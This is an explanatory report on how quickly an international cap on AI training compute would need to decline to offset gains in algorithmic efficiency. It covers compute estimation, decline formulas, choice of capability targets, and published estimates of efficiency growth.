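# How fast an international cap on AI training compute would have to fall

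## What a falling training-compute cap is and how its decline rate is calculated

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train any single AI model. To train a model, a developer runs it over large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Researchers have proposed international agreements centred on such caps to halt or slow the development of the most capable systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement in which the United States and China would lead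 a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

A fixed cap on training compute becomes less effective over time because developers keep finding better training methods and better data, so a run of the same size yields a more capable model each year. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that once developers can train a dangerous model with less compute than the cap allows, governments have to lower the cap. Governments can calculate how fast to lower it if they know how fast training is becoming more efficient.

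### Estimating training compute

For a language model, two numbers nearly settle the total: how many parameters the model has, and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes in training. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, explain why. In the forward pass the model reads a token and makes a prediction, which costs about two operations per parameter. In the backward pass the training software works out how each parameter should change, which costs about four more. Each token therefore costs about six operations per parameter:

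training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's guidelines for AI developers (2025) apply the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula leaves out some operations, mainly those whose number grows with the length of the texts, but the omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count. For models that send each token through only part of the network, the formula counts only the parameters in use. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, needs extra terms. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two further forward passes per token, one to generate the attempts and one through a reference copy of the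 model.

An inspector who knows nothing about the model can instead estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed that the run achieved. The H100, a standard Nvidia AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. That figure assumes the chips run at peak speed throughout, but real training runs achieve 20% to 60% of peak speed.

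There is still some disagreement about what to count. For example, *Measuring Training Compute*, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, leaves out calculations repeated only to save memory and model versions that the developer discards. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. Errors of this size are small compared with the yearly change in efficiency.

### Why agreements would limit compute

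The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues work, would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can tell with confidence what a model will be able to do until it exists. A developer can, however, use the formula to calculate training compute from a training plan before training starts. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, developers of all but the smallest models would have to report a FLOP estimate before the run begins. Scher and colleagues call computational resources an "available proxy" for capability.

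Finding out after training may be too late, because a finished model is hard to contain. Barnett points out that the weights are a file that anyone with access can copy, so a state could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can then run it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) adds that outsiders such as cloud providers can verify how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design, and that a developer using the same methods cannot cut compute without losing capability.

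Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy. It correlates with a model's loss (its error in predicting text), loss correlates with capability, and capability correlates with risk, but none of these correlations is tight. They would therefore use a compute threshold mainly to pick out models for closer examination, much as the European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models above 10^25 FLOP. A cap depends much more on the proxy. When a threshold only triggers reporting and testing, evaluating the finished model can correct for a badly placed threshold. If a cap is too high, the mistake may be discovered only after someone trains a dangerous model. A cap that is too low may never be recognized as such, because nobody can train the models it blocks to show that they are harmless.

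### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. The efficiency rate, a, measures its yearly change as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. It includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms, and the research organisation Epoch AI thinks data may account for most of the gain.

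The best-known value of *a* is 3, which comes from a statistical study of past language models. At that rate, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 two years later. Barnett cites estimates ranging from 3 to 60.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes algorithmic progress both as needing less compute for the same capability and as getting more capability from the same compute. The second is a problem for a fixed cap, because models trained with the permitted compute become more capable over time. Effective compute measures this gain by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained since a reference year. If efficiency triples each year (a = 3), a run of 10^24 FLOP two years after the reference year has an effective compute of 9 × 10^24 FLOP,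 so it produces a model as capable as one trained with nine times the compute using the reference year's methods.

The decline rate of a cap set in FLOP depends only on algorithmic progress. Falling chip prices let more developers afford a training run at the cap, but they do not change the capability of the resulting model. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), by contrast, models what a fixed budget buys over time, so it multiplies the starting compute by two growth factors, one for algorithms and one for hardware.

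### The decline rule

Let C0 be the cap on the day it takes effect, and let governments divide it by a factor g every year. After t years the cap is

C(t) = C0 / g^t

Over the same period efficiency has grown by a factor of a^t. The effective compute of the largest legal run is the product of the two:

effective compute allowed = C0 × (a/g)^t

The ratio a/g determines how the capability of the largest legal training run changes over time. If g equals a, that capability stays the same every year. Heim and Koessler make the same point, writing that lowering a threshold at the pace of efficiency gains would keep it tied to a given level of capability. The permitted capability shrinks if g is larger than a and grows without limit if g is smaller, in which case the cap only delays the capability it was meant to prevent.

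The length of the delay depends on how much room the cap left at the outset. Call this room the margin, M: the compute that would reach the unwanted capability with the methods of the starting date, divided by C0. The cap fails when the allowed effective compute has grown by a factor of M, that is, when (a/g)^t = M. Taking logarithms gives

years until the margin is used up = ln M / ln(a/g)

If the margin M is 100, a flat cap (g = 1) lasts 4.2 years when a is 3, 2 years when a is 10, and 1.1 years when a is 60. A cap that falls more slowly than efficiency improves only delays the loss of the margin. If governments cut the cap 3-fold a year while efficiency improves 10-fold, the ratio a/g is 3.3 and the margin is gone after 3.8 years, slightly sooner than under a flat cap with a = 3.

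Nobody knows the margin M. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that no one can say how much compute a dangerous system needs, so the value of 100 used here is only an illustration. Because the time until a cap fails depends on the logarithm of M, this uncertainty matters less than it might seem. Under a flat cap, a margin ten times larger adds 2.1 years if a is 3 and one year if a is 10. A larger margin delays the failure of a cap that falls too slowly but cannot prevent it.

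The margin also begins to shrink before the cap takes effect. The institute imagines its agreement taking effect one to two years after it proposed the number. Over two years, a margin of 100 falls to 11 if a is 3, and to 1, which is no margin, if a is 10.

### Halving times

Many studies report efficiency gains as a halving time, the time in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by half. The conversion is

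halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln a

The table applies it to four rates. It also shows how long a flat cap with a margin of 100 would last, and the level that a cap of 10^24 FLOP would reach after five years if governments lowered it at the full efficiency rate.

| Efficiency rate (a) | Halving time | Life of a flat cap, M = 100 | 10^24 FLOP cap after five years, g = a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 7.6 months | 4.2 years | 4 × 10^21 FLOP |
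| 10× a year | 3.6 months | 2.0 years | 10^19 FLOP |
| 20× a year | 2.8 months | 1.5 years | 3 × 10^17 FLOP |
| 60× a year | 2.0 months | 1.1 years | 1 × 10^15 FLOP |

Measurement errors can also be expressed in halving times. According to Erben and colleagues, estimates of a training run's compute based on the model's design and on its chips differ by at most a factor of two, even when some of the inputs are guesses. A factor of two is one halving time, so the largest disagreement over a run's size matters about as much as lowering the cap two to eight months late.

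In the formula the cap falls smoothly, but a real agreement would lower it in steps, and the allowed effective compute would rise between them. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs updating. Over two months, the allowed effective compute would grow by a factor of 1.2 if a is 3, 1.5 if a is 10 and 2 if a is 60. If the cap were revised yearly, it would grow by the full yearly factor a between revisions, so the margin would have to be at least that large.

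### What a falling cap would permit

The last column of the table is easier to understand in terms of hardware. After five years of 3-fold yearly cuts, 16 H100s at full speed could reach the cap in about three days. After five years of 10-fold cuts, a single H100 could reach it in under three hours, and after five years of 60-fold cuts, in little more than a second. Barnett expects compute-based governance to become infeasible at some point as the cap falls, for instance once a single consumer chip can train a dangerous model.

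Models also shrink as the cap falls. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimates the best number of parameters for a given compute budget. Its main estimates are somewhat more than 67 billion parameters for 10^24 FLOP, between 1 and 10 billion for 4 × 10^21 FLOP, and fewer than 400 million for 10^19 FLOP.

How capable that last model is depends on the true value of a. If efficiency improves 10-fold a year, the model is as capable as the largest legal model was on the first day, and the cap has worked as intended. If the true rate is 3, a cap that falls 10-fold a year cuts the permitted effective compute by a factor of about 400 in five years and outlaws much harmless work. If the cap instead falls 3-fold a year and the true rate is 10, permitted effective compute grows about 400-fold over the same period.

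### The assumptions behind the rule

The rule assumes that a has the same value every year, for every developer and for every kind of capability, so that governments could write a single schedule in advance and keep to it.

It also assumes that an improvement in method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Epoch AI describes this with a graph of capability against training compute, where each improvement shifts the whole line sideways without changing its slope. If the proportion saved varied with the size of the run, so would a, and a rate measured on very large models would not apply to the smaller ones that remain legal.

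Finally, the rule assumes that the cap doesn't affect how fast efficiency improves. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), however, efficiency growth depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments, so a policy that restricted those experiments would also lower a.

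## Which capability level the cap is meant to hold fixed

The decline rule can hold any level of capability steady, so governments have to choose one. Their choice sets the margin M, the gap between the starting cap and the level they want to prevent. It also affects the efficiency rate, because the compute a developer needs falls faster for some capabilities than for others.

### Possible targets

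The strictest target is a freeze, under which nobody may train a model more capable than the best one that existed when the agreement began. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in explaining its own thresholds, suggests that a freeze might appeal to people worried about job loss, since even small improvements on current models could have a large effect. A freeze also has the practical advantage that governments can test new models against one that already exists.

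The institute wants to prevent anyone from training an artificial superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) or another unacceptably dangerous system. It hopes the dangerous level of capability is above that of the best existing models, but does not know how far above. In principle, this target allows more useful AI than a freeze would, and the institute accepts that setting the cap too low would lose a lot of value.

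It nevertheless puts its cap below the frontier, the level of the most capable existing models, citing both the uncertainty about compute and signs that dangerous capabilities may be close. AI companies have said they cannot rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and there is anecdotal evidence that AI is speeding up research inside the companies. The institute compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It admits that even its own cap is a gamble, since someone might be able to train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the methods and data available when the agreement starts.

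People could keep using models that already exceed the cap. Scher and colleagues note that developers will have published the weights of many of them, so governments cannot prevent their use. But governments can prevent large modifications, so the draft agreement also limits further training of old models. Without that limit, a developer could get past a freeze by improving a frontier model with a legal amount of compute.

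A government might instead care about one hazardous ability, such as designing pathogens. A cap on general training runs is poorly suited to this target, because a specialised model may need very little compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and took only 10^20 FLOP to train, about a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 at around the same time. Similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. Heim and Koessler would leave part of the risk from such low-compute models to other regulations.

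Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts about several possible justifications for compute thresholds and found no consensus on how to justify specific thresholds. One possible justification was the compute used to train existing models, which fits a freeze. Another was scaling laws, the measured relations between compute and performance, which a government would need to locate a danger level.

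### How the target changes the schedule

Suppose, for illustration, that the best existing model took 10^26 FLOP to train and a dangerous one would take 10^28 with current methods. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would then leave a margin of 100 times if the goal is to freeze capabilities at the existing level, and 10,000 times if the goal is to stay below the dangerous level.

If the agreement has to last T years, the allowed effective compute may grow by a factor of M in that time but no more. The decline rule then gives the slowest permissible decline:

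g = a / M^(1/T)

The table applies this to an agreement of ten years, assuming that efficiency improves 10-fold a year.

| Starting cap | Target | Margin (M) | Life of a flat cap | Slowest decline that lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Freeze | 100 | 2 years | 6.3× a year |
| 10^24 FLOP | Danger level | 10,000 | 4 years | 4.0× a year |
| 10^26 FLOP | Freeze | 1 | none | 10× a year |
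| 10^26 FLOP | Danger level | 100 | 2 years | 6.3× a year |

If the cap equals the training compute of the best existing model, a freeze has no margin, and governments would have to lower the cap at the full efficiency rate from the first day. In the other cases they could lower it more slowly at first, but the margin would be gone after ten years and the cap would then have to fall at the full rate. The proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares set their strict caps from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. For a given target, that thousandfold difference in margin equals three years of progress if *a* is 10 and about six if *a* is 3.

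Training a specialised tool the size of AlphaFold takes about one ten-thousandth of the compute that a cap of 10^24 FLOP allows. If the cap fell only as fast as training became more efficient, it would stay ten thousand times too high to stop such tools indefinitely. A cap low enough to stop them would also outlaw nearly all other training.

Delay affects the targets in opposite ways. According to Heim and Koessler, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4-fold a year. If the agreement began two years late with the same cap, the best existing model would have taken about 16 times as much compute to train. The margin for a freeze would grow from 100 to 1,600, while the margin below the danger level would shrink from 10,000 to 100. In this example, training a dangerous model would by then take 10^26 FLOP, less than developers were already using in their largest runs,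 so a freeze would preserve a level of capability that was already dangerous.

### Choosing a yardstick

To check that capability has stayed level, governments need a way to measure it. Two tests that rank all models in the same order would give the same efficiency rate at matching scores, even if their units differ. Tests give different rates when they measure different skills, or when developers have prepared their models for one test more than for another.

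Much research on scaling measures models by their loss, which is their error in predicting text. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, so developers can forecast it from small experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that loss is meaningless until someone connects it to what a model can do in the world. Pilz and colleagues point out that a small increase in compute sometimes brings a large jump in an ability, such as adding three-digit numbers. A cap that let loss improve only slightly could still allow such a jump. Loss on ordinary text also misses much of what a model gains after the first large training phase, such as skill at working through a problem in steps. A cap lowered at a rate based on loss may therefore fall too slowly for a government that cares about what models can do.

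Benchmarks, standard sets of test questions, are closer to real abilities, but the rate depends on the benchmark. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used data on 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025 to separate the effect of compute from those of release date and developer. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, improvements shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the period. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the factor was 11. They suspect some developers targeted mathematics in particular. Spread over the roughly 20 months between the middle of the first release period and the middle of the last, these factors equal about 3.5 and 4.4 a year. After five years, a cap based on MATH Level 5 would be about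 a third of one based on MMLU-Pro.

No single benchmark could serve for a ten-year agreement anyway. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes, most reach their maximum scores within years or even months, after which they cannot register further progress. The paper's solution is to combine them. It assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that the model's score depends on the difference between them:

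score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The paper fits all the values together to place 179 models on one scale using 38 benchmarks, even though many of the models never took the same tests. Epoch AI uses this method for its Capabilities Index.

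The result still depends on the choice of benchmarks. The collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight. A single number also doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than the method predicted on a programming test and lower on one that involved images. A cap tied to such an index might hold average capability steady while programming ability, which matters for cyberattacks, continued to rise.

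Another yardstick is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given rate of success, measured by how long the task takes a person. It may be the easiest to relate to danger, since a government can picture what it would mean for an AI to finish a month-long research project alone. In *A Rosetta Stone*, the combined index accounts for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), against 62% for a typical single benchmark. The fitted relation is

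time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The paper estimates that C would rise by about 0.3 a year if training compute stayed constant. By this formula, the time horizon of the largest legal model would roughly triple every year under a flat cap. The uncertainty range for C, 0.1 to 0.5 a year, corresponds to the time horizon growing 1.4-fold to 6-fold a year.

### How efficiency gains spread capabilities

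A more efficient training method lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The method also lets every developer reach a higher level than before on the same budget, which they call the performance effect. Their model also covers cheaper chips, which a cap set in FLOP does not have to offset.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with large companies at the frontier, smaller companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academic groups with little compute. At first nobody can train a model with a certain ability, "Capability X". Large companies can after one improvement in efficiency, and smaller companies and eventually individuals can after further improvements. By then the large companies have moved on to new capabilities. For simplicity, the example assumes that budgets stay constant,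 that everyone learns of improvements at the same time, and that developers have access only to models they train themselves. In reality the leading companies have raised their spending fastest and keep some methods secret, which lengthens their lead.

A cap would hold large companies to the same limit on training compute as everyone else. If the cap is below the frontier, both effects at first lead only to capabilities that already exist. The access effect brings an old capability within the legal limit, and for a developer training at that limit, this is also the performance effect. Further efficiency gains produce new capabilities only once the largest legal run can match the best existing model.

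A freeze would also make defence harder. Pilz and colleagues hope leading developers can use their stronger models to protect others, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. They also observe that the leaders' advantage shrinks when their models reach a performance ceiling, because others continue to catch up. A freeze would impose such a ceiling by law, so the best models would stay as they were while new legal models approached them. Some convergence may happen even without a cap. A brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) predicts that cheaply trained models will approach the best ones over time, because each additional dollar of compute brings less improvement.

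### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Anyone with data on compute and test scores can measure it by finding the model that used the least training compute at each capability level. Frontier progress is the contribution of better algorithms and data to capabilities that no model has yet reached. It is harder to measure because the most capable models have usually used more compute too, so researchers have to estimate what those models would have achieved without the extra compute.

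Catch-up is likely to be faster because later developers know that the goal is attainable, often know something about how the leader reached it, and can train on the stronger model's outputs. Direct measurements of catch-up tend to give the higher values in the published range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

Mertens and colleagues find a large difference between progress at the frontier and progress at a modest fixed score. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top scorers in the first and last parts of their data, training compute rose by a factor of nearly 5,000, enough to account for the entire improvement on MMLU-Pro. At a modest fixed score, the least compute a major developer needed fell 50-fold. That is much more than the 7.5-fold shared improvement because it includes techniques that individual companies kept to themselves. A cap has to offset the progress of the most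 efficient developer, so one based on the average developer's rate would fall too slowly.

Their result probably understates frontier progress since 2024 because the study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *A Rosetta Stone*, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A lesser problem is that the compute figures for several leading models are outside estimates, although the pattern holds without them.

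Frontier progress may also depend partly on large training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* suggests that some improvements help only at large scale, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growth in compute may explain most of the measured gains. If so, a low cap would slow frontier progress and have less of it to offset.

Which rate matters depends on where the cap stands. If the cap is below the training compute of the best existing models, legal models improve at the catch-up rate, and a government that wants to preserve the gap between the two has to lower the cap at that rate. If the cap is at or above the frontier, frontier progress matters from the first day, because developers can use new methods to reach new capabilities. Catch-up progress also matters as soon as governments start lowering such a cap, because developers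 can use it to match the old frontier with smaller runs.

For a government concerned only with a danger level above the frontier, how long a flat cap would keep legal models below that level depends heavily on whether catch-up gains carry over to new capabilities. In the earlier example, the cap is 10^24 FLOP, the best existing model is at 10^26 and the danger level is at 10^28. Suppose catch-up is 10-fold a year and frontier progress is 3-fold. Legal models would match the best existing one after two years. If the gains came entirely from copying stronger models, they would not help legal models go further, and those models would reach the danger level 8.4 years after the start. If the gains came from generally better methods, they would also have cut the compute needed for a dangerous model by a factor of 100 in the first two years. Frontier progress would cover the remaining factor of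 100 in another 4.2 years, for a total of 6.2 years. Nobody knows how much would carry over, so a government that sets its cap below the frontier as a precaution has reason to plan for the catch-up rate.

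## Estimates from statistical models of published AI systems

To build a statistical model like the one behind the 3-fold rate, a researcher records the training compute, test performance and release date of published AI systems. The researcher then assumes an equation that links the three and finds the constants that best fit the data. One part of the equation predicts how much a system's performance should improve with extra compute. Any further improvement associated with a later release date counts as efficiency.

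How fast the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen depends on the level chosen. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that fitting an equation in effect averages over all levels. This method is more complicated than tracking a single level, needs a lot of data, which is rarely available, and assumes a relation between compute and performance that is unlikely to be exactly right.

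### The 2024 estimate of 3-fold a year

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text. Most of the results came from about 200 papers, and the researchers tested 25 models themselves. They had all the information they needed for 231 models, dating from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss and looked only at pre-training, the first large training phase, so their estimate leaves out gains from fine-tuning or from prompting a model to reason in steps.

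They started from an established scaling law:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its dataset were. The other two terms are the errors due to having too few parameters and too little data. To include progress, Ho and colleagues assume that every parameter and every token becomes worth more each year:

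effective parameters = N × exp(r × t)

effective data = D × exp(s × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two growth rates add up, and the efficiency rate is

a = exp(r + s)

The fit yields r and s only indirectly. For data, it estimates how fast the error shrinks each year (c) and how fast it shrinks as the dataset grows (the exponent β). The growth rate of effective data is the ratio of the two, s = c/β. If a year of progress reduces the error a lot while extra data reduces it only a little, that year was worth a large increase in data. An inaccurate estimate of β therefore makes the estimate of s inaccurate too.

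Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in those models' loss. It implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold fall each year (interval 1.8 to 6.4).

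The version they published later is less certain. Its preferred equation gives a halving time of 6.1 months, or 3.9-fold a year. When Ho and colleagues pool the results of all the equations, the median is 7.5 months, or 3-fold a year. The pooled interval runs from about 2 to 22 months, or 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, which is the interval Epoch AI now quotes. With a margin of 100, a flat cap would last 11 years at the slow end and 1.1 years at the fast end. Epoch AI attributes the wider interval to updated data, but the choice of equation also matters, since the preferred equation alone gives a 90% interval of 2.1-fold to 12-fold a year. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest rates. Some research, such as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), still uses the older, narrower interval.

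If better methods cut the compute needed 3-fold a year, the gain from 2014 to 2023 compounds to the equivalent of 22,000 times more compute. Ho and colleagues caution that they do not see a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it contributed more to the improvement than better methods did.

Some of the progress came in a single step with the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017 and now the basis of most language models. To measure its effect, Ho and colleagues added to their equation a factor that lowers the loss of the 103 transformers in their data relative to the 127 other models. The design cut the avoidable part of the loss by only 5.4%, but at 10^25 FLOP, matching that cut with compute alone would take 9.6 times as much compute (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5). An earlier version of the paper estimated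 7.2 times. Either figure equals about two years of average progress. If developers found something comparable while a cap was falling 3-fold a year, governments would have to bring forward about two years of cuts.

### Estimates based on a combined capability index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaces loss with its combined capability score, C, and assumes a straight-line relation with the logarithm of training compute, F:

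C = k × ln F + b

The slope k is the gain in capability from more compute. The constant b stands for the quality of a model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the efficiency rate is

a = exp(Δb / k)

Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share the same methods. The paper uses three families of four Llama models and assumes that Meta trained each family with a single recipe. The average slope across the families gives a k of 0.168. The paper then subtracts the effect of compute from each model's capability score to get b. Among the most capable models of their time, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The efficiency rate is therefore exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold a year.

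The result depends heavily on k:

| Models used to estimate k | k | Efficiency rate (a) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× a year | 2–10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× a year | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× a year | 7–50× |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 2.7× a year | 1.1–6.5× |
| All models, with release date included | about 0.12 | 20× a year | 7–40× |

A low k raises the estimate in two ways. It leaves more of the observed improvement to be explained by b, and it makes each unit of b equivalent to more compute. The intervals for the three families include the uncertainty in the trend of b but not in k. Each value of k comes from four models, so the true uncertainty is larger. The paper describes the Llama 3.1 result as suspicious but reports no strong reason to drop it.

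The last two rows use models from many developers. The first draws a single line through all the models. Later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so this line overstates the effect of compute and understates efficiency gains. The second uses ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a straight line, to estimate the effects of compute and release date together, but because the two rose together, the data do not show clearly how much each contributed. A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell at the full efficiency rate would be 7 × 10^21 FLOP after five years by the first fit and 3 × 10^17 FLOP by the second. These results differ by a factor of more than 20,000, although both fits come from the same paper.

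Other variations change the estimate less. Including distilled models gives about 5-fold a year. Tracking the models with the highest b, instead of the most capable ones, gives about 9-fold, which may be more relevant to a cap because it follows the most efficient developers. A rough check that directly compares models of similar capability gives a median of about 10-fold.

Developers may also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. The paper compared capability scores based on benchmarks that leading companies report with scores based on benchmarks they do not. Scores from the reported benchmarks were only 0.12 higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

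### An estimate based on time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker take a similar approach in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, but measure capability by time horizon. They assume that time horizon rises as a fixed power of effective compute, and estimate the exponent at 0.454 from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Doubling effective compute would therefore lengthen the time horizon by about 37%.

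Time horizons doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. With time horizons scaling as effective compute to the power 0.454, effective compute must have grown about 14-fold a year. If training compute grew about 4-fold a year, better methods account for the remaining factor of about 3.4, which is the efficiency rate. Using the actual compute figures for the models in their data, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate a rate of 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 2-fold to 37-fold.

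Their estimate includes some gains from post-training, which Ho and colleagues leave out. Its main weakness is that it derives the power from only two model families. Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same data, whereas developers of leading models have probably increased data and parameters together. Extra compute may therefore have helped the larger Llama models less than it normally would. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker correct for this by calculating how much compute a well-balanced run would have needed to reach the same loss. *A Rosetta Stone* uses training compute without this correction, so its estimates may understate k and overstate efficiency.

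The estimate is also an average over six years, and progress may have sped up since 2024. *A Rosetta Stone* cites evidence that the doubling time of time horizons fell from 7 months to 4 months that year, and its own index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. With the rest of the calculation unchanged, a 4-month doubling time would imply that efficiency improves about 24-fold a year. Some of the acceleration may have come from additional compute, including post-training compute that public figures miss. Ho and colleagues looked for a change in their older data and found a marked difference between the periods before and after 2017, but little difference at other dates. Their method could have missed a modest acceleration.

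### Differences between developers

The equation that Ho and colleagues use treats all developers as equally efficient at any given date. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this could badly distort the result, because developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work, often in small experiments. Suppose a developer with better methods can release the leading model with a modest dataset, while a rival with worse methods needs a huge one to keep up. The large dataset then appears to bring little benefit, so the estimate of β is too low and the estimate of efficiency growth, which equals c/β, is too high.

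The error could also go the other way. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit counts some of the benefit of their methods as a benefit of scale and so understates efficiency growth. Whitfill sees plausible arguments for errors in both directions. To gauge their size, he simulated results for the dataset sizes and dates in the 2024 study, with a true growth rate of 45% a year in the value of data. The fit returned 16.5% when better methods went with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they went with smaller ones (a correlation of −0.5). The exact figures depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

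One comparison suggests that the 2024 study overstates progress. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping methods fixed give a β of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04. If the experiments are right and nothing else changes, true growth is about nine times slower. The factor of nine divides the exponent, so growth of 3-fold a year would become 1.13-fold, and the halving time would rise from under 8 months to nearly 6 years. At that rate, a flat cap with a margin of 100 would last almost 38 years.

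Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. The calculation also leaves out parameters and covers only the data term. But Ho later described the objection in Epoch AI's newsletter as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still believes that efficiency improves several-fold a year, partly because different methods support that conclusion. His best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

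The two later studies partly avoid this problem because they measure the effect of compute within families of models that share the same methods, so differences between developers don't distort that part of the estimate. One of them is Whitfill's own paper with Snodin and Becker, and its estimate of 3.5-fold is far above the 1.13-fold that his objection would allow. This is good evidence against the most extreme version of the objection, although both studies depend on a few model families and both use Llama 3.1.

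### Fits from 2026

Mertens and colleagues address the objection more directly by estimating a separate efficiency level for each major developer. Their equation is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + compute effect + period effect + developer effect + remainder

where y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, between 0 and 1. The left-hand side, the log-odds of a correct answer, rises by 0.79 for every tenfold increase in compute. Dividing the other effects by this figure turns them into equivalent amounts of compute. The differences between developers are large. Relative to small developers, DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 60 times. Even after accounting for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets as much from its compute as one at the 10th percentile would from 41 times more.

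Whitfill was therefore right that developers differ, but after allowing for those differences, the improvement shared by all developers is still about 3.5-fold a year. The developer effects are fixed over the whole period, so they do not capture one company improving faster than its rivals. They also cannot correct for a company that chooses a smaller run because a particular model turned out to be efficient. Part of Microsoft's advantage may come from training on text written by stronger models, and the figures do not include the compute used to train those models.

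Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, find less change over time in the top scores at a given level of compute. They evaluated about 2,000 model versions and added existing results for another 5,000, covering 2022 to 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated a boundary near the top of the range of scores at each level of pre-training compute. They fitted it to earlier models and checked whether later ones stayed within it. On four benchmarks, the share of later models within the boundary differed from the prediction by less than 2%. In mathematical reasoning, later models kept exceeding the boundary.

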